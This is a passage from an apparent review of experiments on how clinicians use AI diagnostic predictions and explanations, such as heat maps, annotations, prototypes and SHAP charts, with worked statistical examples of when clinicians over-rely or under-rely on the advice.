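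The radiologists were right on 63.2% of scans before seeing the model's answer and 66.2% after. The model alone was right on 69.3%. The radiologist and the model initially disagreed in 181 of the 600 readings. The radiologists changed their answer in 37 of these and were right in 29. They kept their answer in the other 144 and were right in 64, or 44%.

By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance was 29 of 109 (27%) and relative self-reliance was 64 of 72 (89%). In the ear study, the published counts imply about 85% and 70%, respectively. The dermatology physicians who saw CORA's answers and sources scored about 64% on both measures. The group that was best at resisting wrong advice also rejected the largest share of correct advice.

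The quality of the radiologists' rejections depended on which answer they were rejecting:

| | Model's answer was "cancer" | Model's answer was "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that disagreed with the model | 80 | 101 |
| Of these, right | 53 (66%) | 19 (19%) |
| First answers kept | 65 | 79 |
| Of these, right | 48 (74%) | 16 (20%) |

Radiologists were usually right when they rejected a "cancer" prediction, but usually wrong when they insisted on cancer and the model found none. In the latter cases, 20% of the answers they kept were right, compared with 19% expected if they had chosen at random which of their first answers to keep. These false alarms made up 63 of the 80 harmful departures from the model's predictions in the table. Some may reflect caution rather than bad judgement, because a radiologist may think a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

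In a second experiment, at least a month later, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist a summary of their own accuracy, the model's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. The radiologists then read 100 scans with the model's answer visible from the start. Across 800 readings, they disagreed with the model 173 times and were right in 61 of those cases (35%). Their accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 76.0% for the model alone. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the one in the first experiment. On the 50 scans that appeared in both experiments, the radiologists did no better than before. They rated the model's accuracy at 2.1 out of 5, slightly below the 2.4 they had given before seeing its record.

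### How radiologists misweigh a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI predictions make radiologists less accurate. Stubbornness can't explain this, though it can explain why clinicians gain little from a good model. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For some readings they saw the model's probability for each possible finding, such as 30% for a cloudy area in the lung, but no heat map or reasons. For some readings they also had the patient's clinical history, which the model didn't use.

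The researchers judged the model and the radiologists they tested against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. They measured accuracy by how often each gave a higher probability to a patient with the finding than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists tested.

Seeing the model's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to the model's but, on average, no closer to the panel's opinion. Seeing the clinical history did move them closer to the panel's opinion. The predictions did not improve accuracy on average because gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also became less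 accurate when they had already been confident that the finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine two pieces of evidence:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\cdot\log L+d\cdot\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

$q$ is the probability the radiologist gives the finding without the AI, and $p$ is the probability with it. $L$ is how many times more likely the model's output is if the patient has the finding than if not. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have $b=d=1$, with $L$ adjusted for what the radiologist had already seen. The estimates are 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists give the prediction far too little weight.

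Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 20% likely, then sees a prediction that is ten times more likely if the finding is present than if it is absent. If the prediction is based on separate evidence, the radiologist's probability should rise to 71%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 35%.

A radiologist who gives the prediction too little weight does no worse than they would without seeing it. They adjust their assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change is one that a full update would also have changed. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the prediction as independent of their own reading when both come from the same X-ray.

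Suppose one patient in ten has the finding, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises their estimate to 50%. The model gives 30%. This may be a reason to lower the estimate, because the radiologist has already counted the shadow and the model gives only 30% to an image that contains it. A radiologist who treats the 30% as fresh evidence will instead raise the estimate, because 30% is well above the usual rate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, although they should have lowered them.

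The researchers didn't register this part of the analysis in advance, but of the model versions they compared, only the one with both mistakes reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. It also suggests a way explanations might help. If a heat map showed that the AI had responded to the shadow the radiologist had already noticed, the radiologist might avoid counting it twice. The experiment can't test this because nobody saw a heat map.

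In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) worked out who should decide each case if radiologists keep making these mistakes. They found that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

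### Differences between radiologists

Of the radiologists in this experiment, 48% did better with the model's predictions. That figure alone doesn't show that radiologists differ in how well they use AI, because about half would have done slightly better by chance even if the predictions had affected nobody. A later analysis of the same data, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, found that AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, concluded that AI assistance should be personalised.

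Agarwal and colleagues report that neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicts whether they will benefit from AI assistance, which makes it hard to know whom to personalise it for. They also cite a more promising result, that radiologists who judge their own accuracy better gain more.

The eight prostate radiologists also varied. One initially disagreed with the model on only 8 of 75 scans and kept the original answer on two of them. The other seven initially disagreed on 22 to 29 scans and kept their answers on 18 to 23. Each of the seven was right on between 33% and 55% of the answers they kept. With only about 20 such answers each, chance could explain most of the difference in accuracy.

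The eight clinicians made some of their mistakes on different scans. In the first experiment, a majority vote of their answers, given after they had seen the model's, was right on 73.3% of scans, compared with 69.3% for the model. In the second experiment, the vote was no more accurate than the model (75.0% against 76.0%).

### What the baseline leaves open

The ear doctors, who had no evidence from the model, were right in about a quarter of the cases where they rejected its prediction, and the prostate radiologists, who had an outline of the tumour, were right in 44%. Comparing these rates would be misleading, because the ear model was right 95% of the time and the prostate model 69%.

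The published counts show how much this matters. The prostate radiologists departed from 20% of correct predictions and corrected 35% of wrong ones. The ear doctors departed from about 8% and corrected just over half. If each group kept its rates while the model's accuracy changed, the share of departures that are right would be:

| | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 69% of the time |
|---|---|---|
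| Ear doctors | about 25% (as observed) | about 75% |
| Prostate radiologists | about 8% | 44% (as observed) |

The ear doctors did better at either accuracy, but this doesn't mean that the outline harmed the radiologists. Prostate cancer is hard to see on MRI, while two experts had agreed on each of the ear images. The radiologists had also given their own answer just before they saw the model's, while the ear doctors had given theirs three months earlier. That may be one reason the ear doctors accepted the model's answer so much more often.

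Only a randomised trial with and without the explanation can separate its effect from these other factors, and none of these analyses makes that comparison. The before-and-after studies are also weaker because clinicians sometimes change their answers on a second look, whatever the model predicts. For example, doctors changed 33 ear readings from right to wrong even though the model's prediction matched their first answer. A group that answered twice without any AI would show how common such changes are.

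In both the ear and the prostate study, clinicians who disagreed with the model lost far more accuracy by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones. If they had accepted every prediction, the ear doctors would have been right 95% of the time instead of 90%, and the prostate radiologists 69% instead of 66%. An explanation that only made them follow the model more often, like explanation A in the invented example, could therefore have raised accuracy in either study.

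## Experiments with heat maps and other image explanations

Several experiments on medical images compare clinicians who see a visual explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction. Some also report decisions on correct and wrong predictions separately, so readers can tell whether explanations help clinicians distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones or only lead them to follow the AI more often.

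### What heat maps, annotations and prototypes show

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) made heat maps for chest X-rays with Grad-CAM, a common method published in 2017. Their classifier divides an X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid and calculates 1,024 numbers for each square, each measuring how strongly some feature, such as a texture or an edge, appears there. It combines these numbers into a score for each possible finding.

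Grad-CAM works backwards from the score. For each feature, it calculates how much the score for pneumonia, say, would rise if the feature were slightly stronger, and uses the average over the grid as the feature's weight. Then it adds up the weighted features in each square and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\text{heat}_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the square at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k$ is the feature's weight. Suppose only two features mattered, a cloudy texture with a weight of 2 and a sharp lung edge with a weight of −1. A square with strengths of 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and appears red on the map. A square with strengths of 0 and 4 gets −4, which becomes zero, so it stays uncoloured even though it counted against pneumonia. A doctor deciding whether to reject the prediction therefore sees only what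 raised the score.

The map is also coarse. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each square is 5 cm across. Software blends the squares into smooth areas of colour, but these can only indicate a region of the lung and can't outline a nodule 1 cm wide. The map also shows where the important features were but not what they were, which is the objection Cinà and colleagues report about the highlighted kidney.

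Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because earlier work had found it the most accurate of the common heat-map methods for medical images. But in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that heat maps locate abnormalities less well than networks trained to find them, and that many heat-map methods produce maps that don't depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

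An annotation marks a suspected abnormality with an outline, an arrow or a coloured overlay. Developers can train a network to draw annotations by giving it scans that radiologists have marked by hand. An annotation shows the reader where to look and often how far the abnormality extends, but it doesn't necessarily show which features of the scan led to the model's diagnosis. The model also marks only what it detects, so if it misses a bleed, no annotation will draw the reader's attention to it.

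A prototype is a reference image, or part of one, that the model compares with the patient's. Nicolson and colleagues built a model that uses prototypes to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model stores parts of its training images and measures how closely each one resembles a region of the new image. It then weights the similarities and uses the total to choose an age range of about two weeks. The sonographer sees the matching regions side by side, with the instruction to read them as "this looks like that". These comparisons are part of the model's calculation, unlike the comparison X-rays in Solomon and colleagues' experiment, which only showed the disease that the model had named.

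Even this explanation is incomplete. The model had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so the explanation included only four. Those four accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning after the researchers removed the weak connections, up from 42% before.

### Annotations on brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of annotations. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 novices (doctors from other specialities and trainees) in ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. This design removes differences between readers and between cases from the comparison.

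Annotations reduced under-reliance. They also improved accuracy and confidence, especially in difficult cases with a bleed. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, whereas in Meehl's broken-leg cases the person who overrules the formula knows something decisive.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises that version. The most prominent result is an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). The odds are the number of right decisions for each wrong one. If readers were right 80% of the time without AI, their odds would be 4 to 1, and multiplying by 1.84 gives 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

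This is a large gain, but it comes from comparing *correct* annotated advice with no AI at all. It combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation, and anyone who pays attention to correct advice should become more accurate. The odds ratio therefore can't show whether the annotations helped readers catch the AI's mistakes. That would require knowing what share of wrong predictions readers followed with and without annotations. Neither the abstract by Gaube and colleagues nor Yesil's summary gives these figures or the number of harmful departures that remained.

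Gaube and colleagues found better performance with annotations, but this could be merely because the readers rejected fewer predictions, as clinicians did with explanation A in the invented example. Rejecting fewer predictions would have raised accuracy if fewer than half of the readers' original disagreements with the AI were right, as with the ear doctors and the prostate radiologists.

The trial's main finding, that under-reliance reduced accuracy more than over-reliance, also depends on the mix of cases. With four correct predictions for every wrong one, readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In 50 cases, a reader who rejects 15% of the 40 correct predictions and follows half of the 10 wrong ones makes six errors from under-reliance and five from over-reliance, despite handling wrong advice far worse. The finding can still be true, since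 most useful models are right more often than wrong, and Cabitza and colleagues also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring advice. But it describes the total loss of accuracy at a particular error rate and is weak evidence of which mistake a clinician is more prone to make in a given case.

The benefit was concentrated in scans with a bleed. This fits Fok and Weld's view, since a reader can check a marked bleed more easily than a prediction of no bleed. The same reasoning suggests that annotations should help readers more in rejecting false alarms than in noticing bleeds the AI missed.

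The annotations saved little or no time. Readers with correct annotated advice were 1.8 seconds faster per scan than readers without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Novak (2026) reports a related experiment in which emergency clinicians read head CT scans with an AI that marked the location of suspected abnormalities on the image. With the AI, they detected more critical abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, which would also happen if they simply called more scans abnormal. The experiment compared AI with no AI, so we can't tell from it what the marked locations contributed. In an X-ray study by Tang and colleagues that Kayser and colleagues cite, maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance.

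Another group led by Gaube had tested annotated AI advice on chest X-rays in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), and found that it helped doctors who don't specialise in reading images. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations significantly improved the readings of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists' gains were not statistically significant, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes to begin with.

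All the advice in that study was correct, as its title indicates, so disagreeing with it was always a mistake. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the X-ray would have had a perfect score. The result is good evidence that annotations persuade non-specialists to accept correct advice, but it can't show whether annotations help them recognise wrong advice.

### Heat maps on a biased model

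Amann and colleagues expected explanations to be most useful when a model has a systematic fault, like the one that had learned to recognise a hospital's X-ray machine. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see the AI's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone, as The Hospitalist reports.

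With an ordinary model, predictions alone raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their unaided level, and predictions with heat maps raised it by 4.4. The experiment is too small to show that heat maps caused the extra 1.5 points. Even if all six AI predictions each clinician saw had counted towards this comparison, and clinicians were right about three-quarters of the time, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1.7 points, more than the difference itself. The extra 1.5 points could also have come from clinicians following a mostly correct model a little more often.

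Other predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. These lowered clinicians' accuracy to 11.3 points below the unaided level, which means that clinicians who saw them abandoned correct diagnoses more often than they corrected wrong ones. Clinicians who were also shown heat maps lost about as much accuracy as those who weren't, even though the heat maps contained evidence of the model's fault.

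The heat maps most likely had little effect on these decisions, because clinicians who saw them did neither noticeably better nor noticeably worse with the biased model. They should have done noticeably better if the maps had exposed the bias, and noticeably worse if the maps had mainly increased trust. The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have a lot to do to develop tools that explain a model's specific decisions in a way clinicians can understand. The bedside may also be the wrong place to look for a model's systematic faults. Unlike a developer, a clinician sees one map at a time, usually without knowing what a normal one looks like, and has a patient to diagnose. The result therefore counts against the clinical use that Amann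 and colleagues proposed, but mostly not against use by developers, which Ghassemi also supports.

The experiment covers only half of the test in the second prediction listed earlier, because it had no model with the same number of errors scattered at random. Heat maps might help even less with random errors.

### Good explanations for wrong predictions

Of these experiments, *Fool Me Once?* tells us the most about discrimination, because Kayser and colleagues measured how good each explanation was separately from whether the prediction was correct. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with a short description of the patient. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe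 present or not present. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI was right in 70% of them.

Every participant read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. To produce the written explanations, the researchers trained a language component on sentences from real radiology reports. The explanations described details such as the location and size of what the AI had found. Participants believed they were working with four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

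Three experienced radiologists rated how much of the content of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This differs from faithfulness, because a heat map could mark a truly diseased area that had no influence on the classifier. A good explanation can also accompany a wrong prediction. For instance, a map may correctly mark a cloudy patch in the lung when the AI has wrongly attributed it to bleeding. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

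| | Explanation in the better half | Explanation in the worse half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | "convincing" | "confusing" |
| Prediction wrong | "misleading" | "revealing" |

Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions because gains and losses cancelled out. Averages like this can hide the effects of explanations, and have led many people to conclude that there are none.

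When a correct prediction had a good explanation ("convincing") or a wrong prediction had a poor one ("revealing"), participants who saw a heat map and text together were more accurate than those who saw the suggestion alone, by 4.3 percentage points according to one passage of the paper and 6.3 according to another. When explanation quality and correctness didn't match, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Heat maps with text lowered it by 3.9, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. So poor heat maps made participants less accurate when the prediction was correct, and good ones made wrong predictions more persuasive.

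Participants evidently used the content of the visual explanations, since they would have reacted the same way to good and bad pictures if they had trusted the AI more just because it came with a picture. But using the content helps only to the extent that bad explanations accompany bad predictions, which is the condition for an informative explanation under Bayes' rule.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how often they need to match. With a gain of 6.3 points on matching cases and a loss of 3.9 on the others, the combination of heat map and text raises accuracy overall if more than 38% of cases match:

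$$\frac{3.9}{6.3+3.9}\approx0.38$$

On matching cases, accuracy with heat maps alone was 4.5 points lower than with the combination, which leaves a gain of about 1.8 points over no explanation. Since heat maps lose 4.9 points when they don't match, they need to match in about 73% of cases to break even. If the combination's gain is the smaller figure of 4.3 points, heat maps alone gain nothing even when they match, and can only reduce accuracy. The estimates are imprecise and come from one experiment, so these thresholds shouldn't guide purchasing decisions. They do suggest that a heat map by itself is worth showing only if it signals the model's errors very reliably.

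How often explanations match in practice is unknown. Wrong predictions in the study generally came with much less correct content, which is encouraging. However, the researchers chose 80 of 160 cases partly so that explanations of every quality would appear about equally often. Matches could be more common in a hospital than in the experiment, which could make the average effect better.

The result complicates efforts to improve explanations by making them describe the image more accurately. Suppose a new method always marks the diseased part of the lung precisely. Its maps would help when the model predicts the right disease, but they would look just as good when it predicts the wrong one, so a doctor could no longer use a poor map as a warning.

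When the AI was wrong, participants who saw written explanations alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants with written explanations alone did best, agreeing with the AI in 67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. They seem to have followed the AI more often while paying little attention to quality, as with explanation A in the invented example. Adding the heat map seems to have restored some scrutiny.

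Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped them catch errors. They ranked written explanations first and heat maps last, below even suggestions with no explanation. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. This low opinion of the heat maps may be partly why they caught more errors with them. Time can't explain the difference between text alone and text with a map, since readers spent about 43 seconds per X-ray with either, compared with 36 seconds with no explanation.

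### Reference images for radiologists and sonographers

Prototypes, which are stored examples that the model compares with a new image, might do better than heat maps because the reader can see what the model is comparing as well as where. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes on lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous. Their model first scores features that radiologists use, including how round the nodule is, how sharp its edge is and whether spikes radiate from it. It then finds the most similar stored example for each feature and bases its estimate of malignancy on those examples.

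Six radiologists each assessed 36 nodules. For 12 they saw only the model's estimate, for another 12 they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and the stored examples. The researchers arranged for the model to be wrong about half of the nodules in each set, though its usual accuracy is 93%.

When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose with each addition. When it was wrong, the feature scores made little difference, but adding the stored examples as well lowered accuracy. This suggests that the scores helped radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones, while the examples made them more likely to follow the model either way. Radiologists also tended to become more confident in the model's wrong predictions as they saw more explanation, while their confidence in its correct ones hardly changed.

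The difference between scores and examples makes sense if explanations help by letting radiologists check the model's claims. A radiologist can look at a nodule and see that its edge isn't as sharp as the model's score implies. An example of a sharp-edged nodule illustrates the claim but doesn't make it any easier to refute. However, each combination of explanation and correctness rests on only 36 readings of six nodules, so the standard error can be as large as eight points. The three versions also used different nodules, and one unusually hard set could have produced the pattern. Finally, the radiologists saw a single flat image instead of the three-dimensional scan they normally scroll through, which may have made them more likely than usual to defer to the model.

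When half the predictions are wrong, a tendency to follow the model that is equally strong for correct and wrong predictions causes as many wrong decisions as it prevents. At the model's normal accuracy of 93%, the same tendency would prevent about 13 wrong decisions for each one it caused. A hospital could then record higher accuracy with the stored examples even if its radiologists became worse at catching the model's errors.

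In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with prototypes and heat maps as well, with at least a day between rounds. The sonographers were qualified, but the task was unfamiliar because they normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanations. The model alone was off by 9.4 days.

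The last improvement, of 1.4 days, is about as large as its own standard error. It also conceals very different reactions. Six participants became more accurate with the explanations and four became less accurate, with changes from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. For five of them, the paper also gives the share of estimates that fell within the model's age range:

| Participant (the paper's numbering) | Agreement with the estimate alone | Agreement with explanations | Change in average error |
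|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Participants 0 and 8 illustrate how much of this could come from how closely people followed the model. The model was far more accurate than the people, so anyone who agreed with it more would improve. Participant 0 wrote that seeing the area the model had used increased their trust, and went from agreeing half the time to agreeing almost always. Participant 8 wrote that the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and did worse. Neither had to tell good estimates from bad ones to get these results. Participant 1 improved as much as Participant 0 but barely agreed with the model more often. That could reflect better judgement about when to move towards the model, but it could also be practice,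 since everyone saw the explanations in the third and last round. Participants 4 and 6 agreed with the model every time in both rounds. Their errors still changed, because an estimate can move within the model's two-week range, but only by up to a day, which is too little to mean much.

An estimate of fetal age in days is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues classified decisions by whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. If it was, moving towards the model counted as appropriate reliance, and failing to move counted as under-reliance. If the model was further from the truth, moving towards it counted as over-reliance. For example, if the fetus is 24 weeks old, the sonographer first estimates 20 weeks and the model estimates 23, a final answer of 21 weeks counts as appropriate even though it is three weeks off. By this measure,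 65.8% of decisions were appropriate with the estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

Sonographers who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who had improved, with a correlation of 0.74. This contrasts with the chest X-ray readers who preferred text. But the researchers asked the sonographers about this after the last round, and nothing they knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital would therefore have to test the explanations with each sonographer to find out whether they help. Average confidence rose slightly with explanations, but willingness to use such tools in clinical practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study.

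Both prototype models are relevant to the dispute about faithfulness because they use their reference images in the calculation. This makes the images more faithful than most explanations that a separate method adds afterwards. Even so, the radiologists still followed wrong predictions, and four of the ten participants in the ultrasound study got worse. One of the sonographers complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". They may have shown exactly the comparison the model made, but that didn't help someone who couldn't see the resemblance.

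### Newer models and newer experiments

The technology in these studies is old by the standards of 2026. Kayser and colleagues used an image network and a heat-map method that both date from 2017, and the survey by Jabbour and colleagues and the head CT trial had collected their data by August 2023. The technology's age matters less for how clinicians react to a wrong prediction than for the explanations themselves. In most of these experiments the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong, and a doctor in 2026 sees a coloured patch on an X-ray the same way as before. But a newer model may make fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain could come with more plausible images, so there would be fewer "revealing" cases.

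Later experiments have not overturned the earlier findings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which six breast radiologists with different levels of experience each read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, and then with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between readings. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, who led the study, and his colleagues concluded that an AI recommendation can strongly influence radiologists, who often follow it when it is wrong. As in the ultrasound study, the fixed order makes it hard to separate the effect of the heat maps from the effect of practice. In August 2026 research on skin images, clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

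## Experiments with risk factors, scores and similar cases

Many clinical models use health records instead of images. Cinà and colleagues expect explanations to work better for these models, because clinicians know what a blood pressure reading means but not what a model detected in a patch of pixels.

### Splitting a risk score into contributions

The usual explanation for such a model is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) likens the predicted risk to a debt. The method compares the patient with a reference patient who has typical values and calculates how much each deviation added to the risk, because a blood pressure reading isn't risky in itself.

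Take an invented model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital from three inputs. The reference patient is 60 years old, with a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a lactate of 1, and has a risk of 10%. The patient in the bed is 75, with a pressure of 90 and a lactate of 4, and the model gives a risk of 44%. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), one of the most popular attribution methods, divides the extra 34 points by swapping in the patient's values one at a time:

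| Values taken from the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| age | 14% |
| blood pressure | 16% |
| lactate | 20% |
| age and blood pressure | 20% |
| age and lactate | 24% |
| blood pressure and lactate | 40% |
| all three | 44% |

Age adds 4 points whenever it comes in. The low blood pressure adds 6 points if the lactate is still normal but 20 if it is already high, because this model treats the combination as much more dangerous than either alone. SHAP averages over every order in which the values could come in. Lactate comes before blood pressure in half of those orders, so the contribution of blood pressure is

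$$\tfrac12\times6+\tfrac12\times20=13$$

The same calculation gives lactate ½ × 10 + ½ × 24 = 17. The contributions add up to the prediction:

$$44=10+4+13+17$$

The clinician sees three bars, or sometimes just the names of three risk factors in order of size. The clinician can easily check some of these, for example by measuring the blood pressure again in case the cuff was loose, or by recalling that the patient has just had a convulsion, which would explain the lactate. The list also shows that the model doesn't use the patient's cancer diagnosis.

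Clinicians can't check the sizes of the bars at the bedside. Nothing they observe there shows whether a lactate of 4 should add 17 points or 7, and the chart doesn't show that 7 of the 17 come from the combination with low blood pressure. Even if the patient's true risk were 20%, the bars would look the same and add up to 44. Their sizes also depend on the reference patient. If that patient's lactate were also 4, this patient's lactate would contribute nothing. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a review of models for patients with a shunt in the liver, warns that SHAP values depend on the model, the comparison group and assumptions about correlated inputs, and don't prove that a prediction is correct.

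Clinicians can misread even the direction of a bar in an explanation chart. *An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction* shows a chart for one patient in which weight raised the predicted risk while age and blood pressure lowered it. The last two bars mean only that this patient's age and blood pressure lowered the model's output relative to its baseline, but the paper calls them "protective factors" and suggests that clinicians compare such charts with their medical intuition. A clinician who did so might reject the prediction because they don't believe that blood pressure protects the heart.

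Clinicians seem to like explanations that match their expectations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff praised SHAP charts, and many said that the explanations fitted their experience. One expected a blood marker of heart strain to matter most, and the chart showed that it did. By the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, such a match is evidence that the prediction is right only if matches are less common when predictions are wrong. But a model can rank the expected marker first for every patient, including those for whom its prediction is wrong.

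### How far an explanation moves people

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, measured whether explanations make health workers move their estimates towards a model's prediction. They analysed the answers of 28 people, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read two patients' past diagnoses and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that each patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the model's prediction and gave a second estimate. For one of the patients, the prediction came with an explanation that coloured the past diagnoses that had most influenced it, and added diagnoses that the patient didn't have but that would have changed the prediction.

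The main measure was the weight of advice, the distance a person's estimate moves as a share of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{WOA}=\frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

Here $I$ is the initial estimate, $F$ is the final estimate and $A$ is the advice. The model only predicted a heart attack or no heart attack, so Panigutti and colleagues counted a predicted heart attack as 100%. If the model predicts a heart attack and a nurse goes from 40% to 60%, the nurse has moved 20 of the 60 points towards the model's prediction, which gives a weight of advice of 0.33. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

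The median was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At least half the participants therefore didn't change their estimate when they saw the prediction alone.

But the formula doesn't include the patient's actual outcome. The nurse's move from 40% to 60% is an improvement if the patient is about to have a heart attack and a mistake if not. The weight of advice is 0.33 in both cases. Because the formula uses absolute values, a nurse who went from 40% down to 20% would also score 0.33, despite moving away from the model's prediction.

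Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the model had correctly predicted a heart attack. Following the model was always right, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would also have moved people towards a wrong prediction. There is some reason to worry that it would, because the explanation influenced participants even though it left most of them unsatisfied and didn't raise their stated trust in the model.

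Studies of acceptance have the same limitation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a model's results more readily with a clinical explanation than with the results alone or with SHAP values. They may have understood the advice better, or the familiar medical language may have persuaded them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) gives some support to the second possibility. In its experiments with medical students and the general public, an explanation's format often affected trust and how well people felt they understood it, while its content often did not. Participants tended to prefer text.

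Explanations don't always change decisions more than the advice alone. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for past patients with sepsis. The doctors saw each patient's data either alone or with the doses colleagues had given in similar cases, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses and an explanation. Seeing the AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose for the same patient using the data alone. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The shifts in vasopressor dose were also about equal.

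The explanation wasn't well suited to the decision. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses based on the group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This is a reason to put the patient in the group, but not to think that the dose suits the group, which is what the doctor has to judge. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. How useful doctors found the explanations didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

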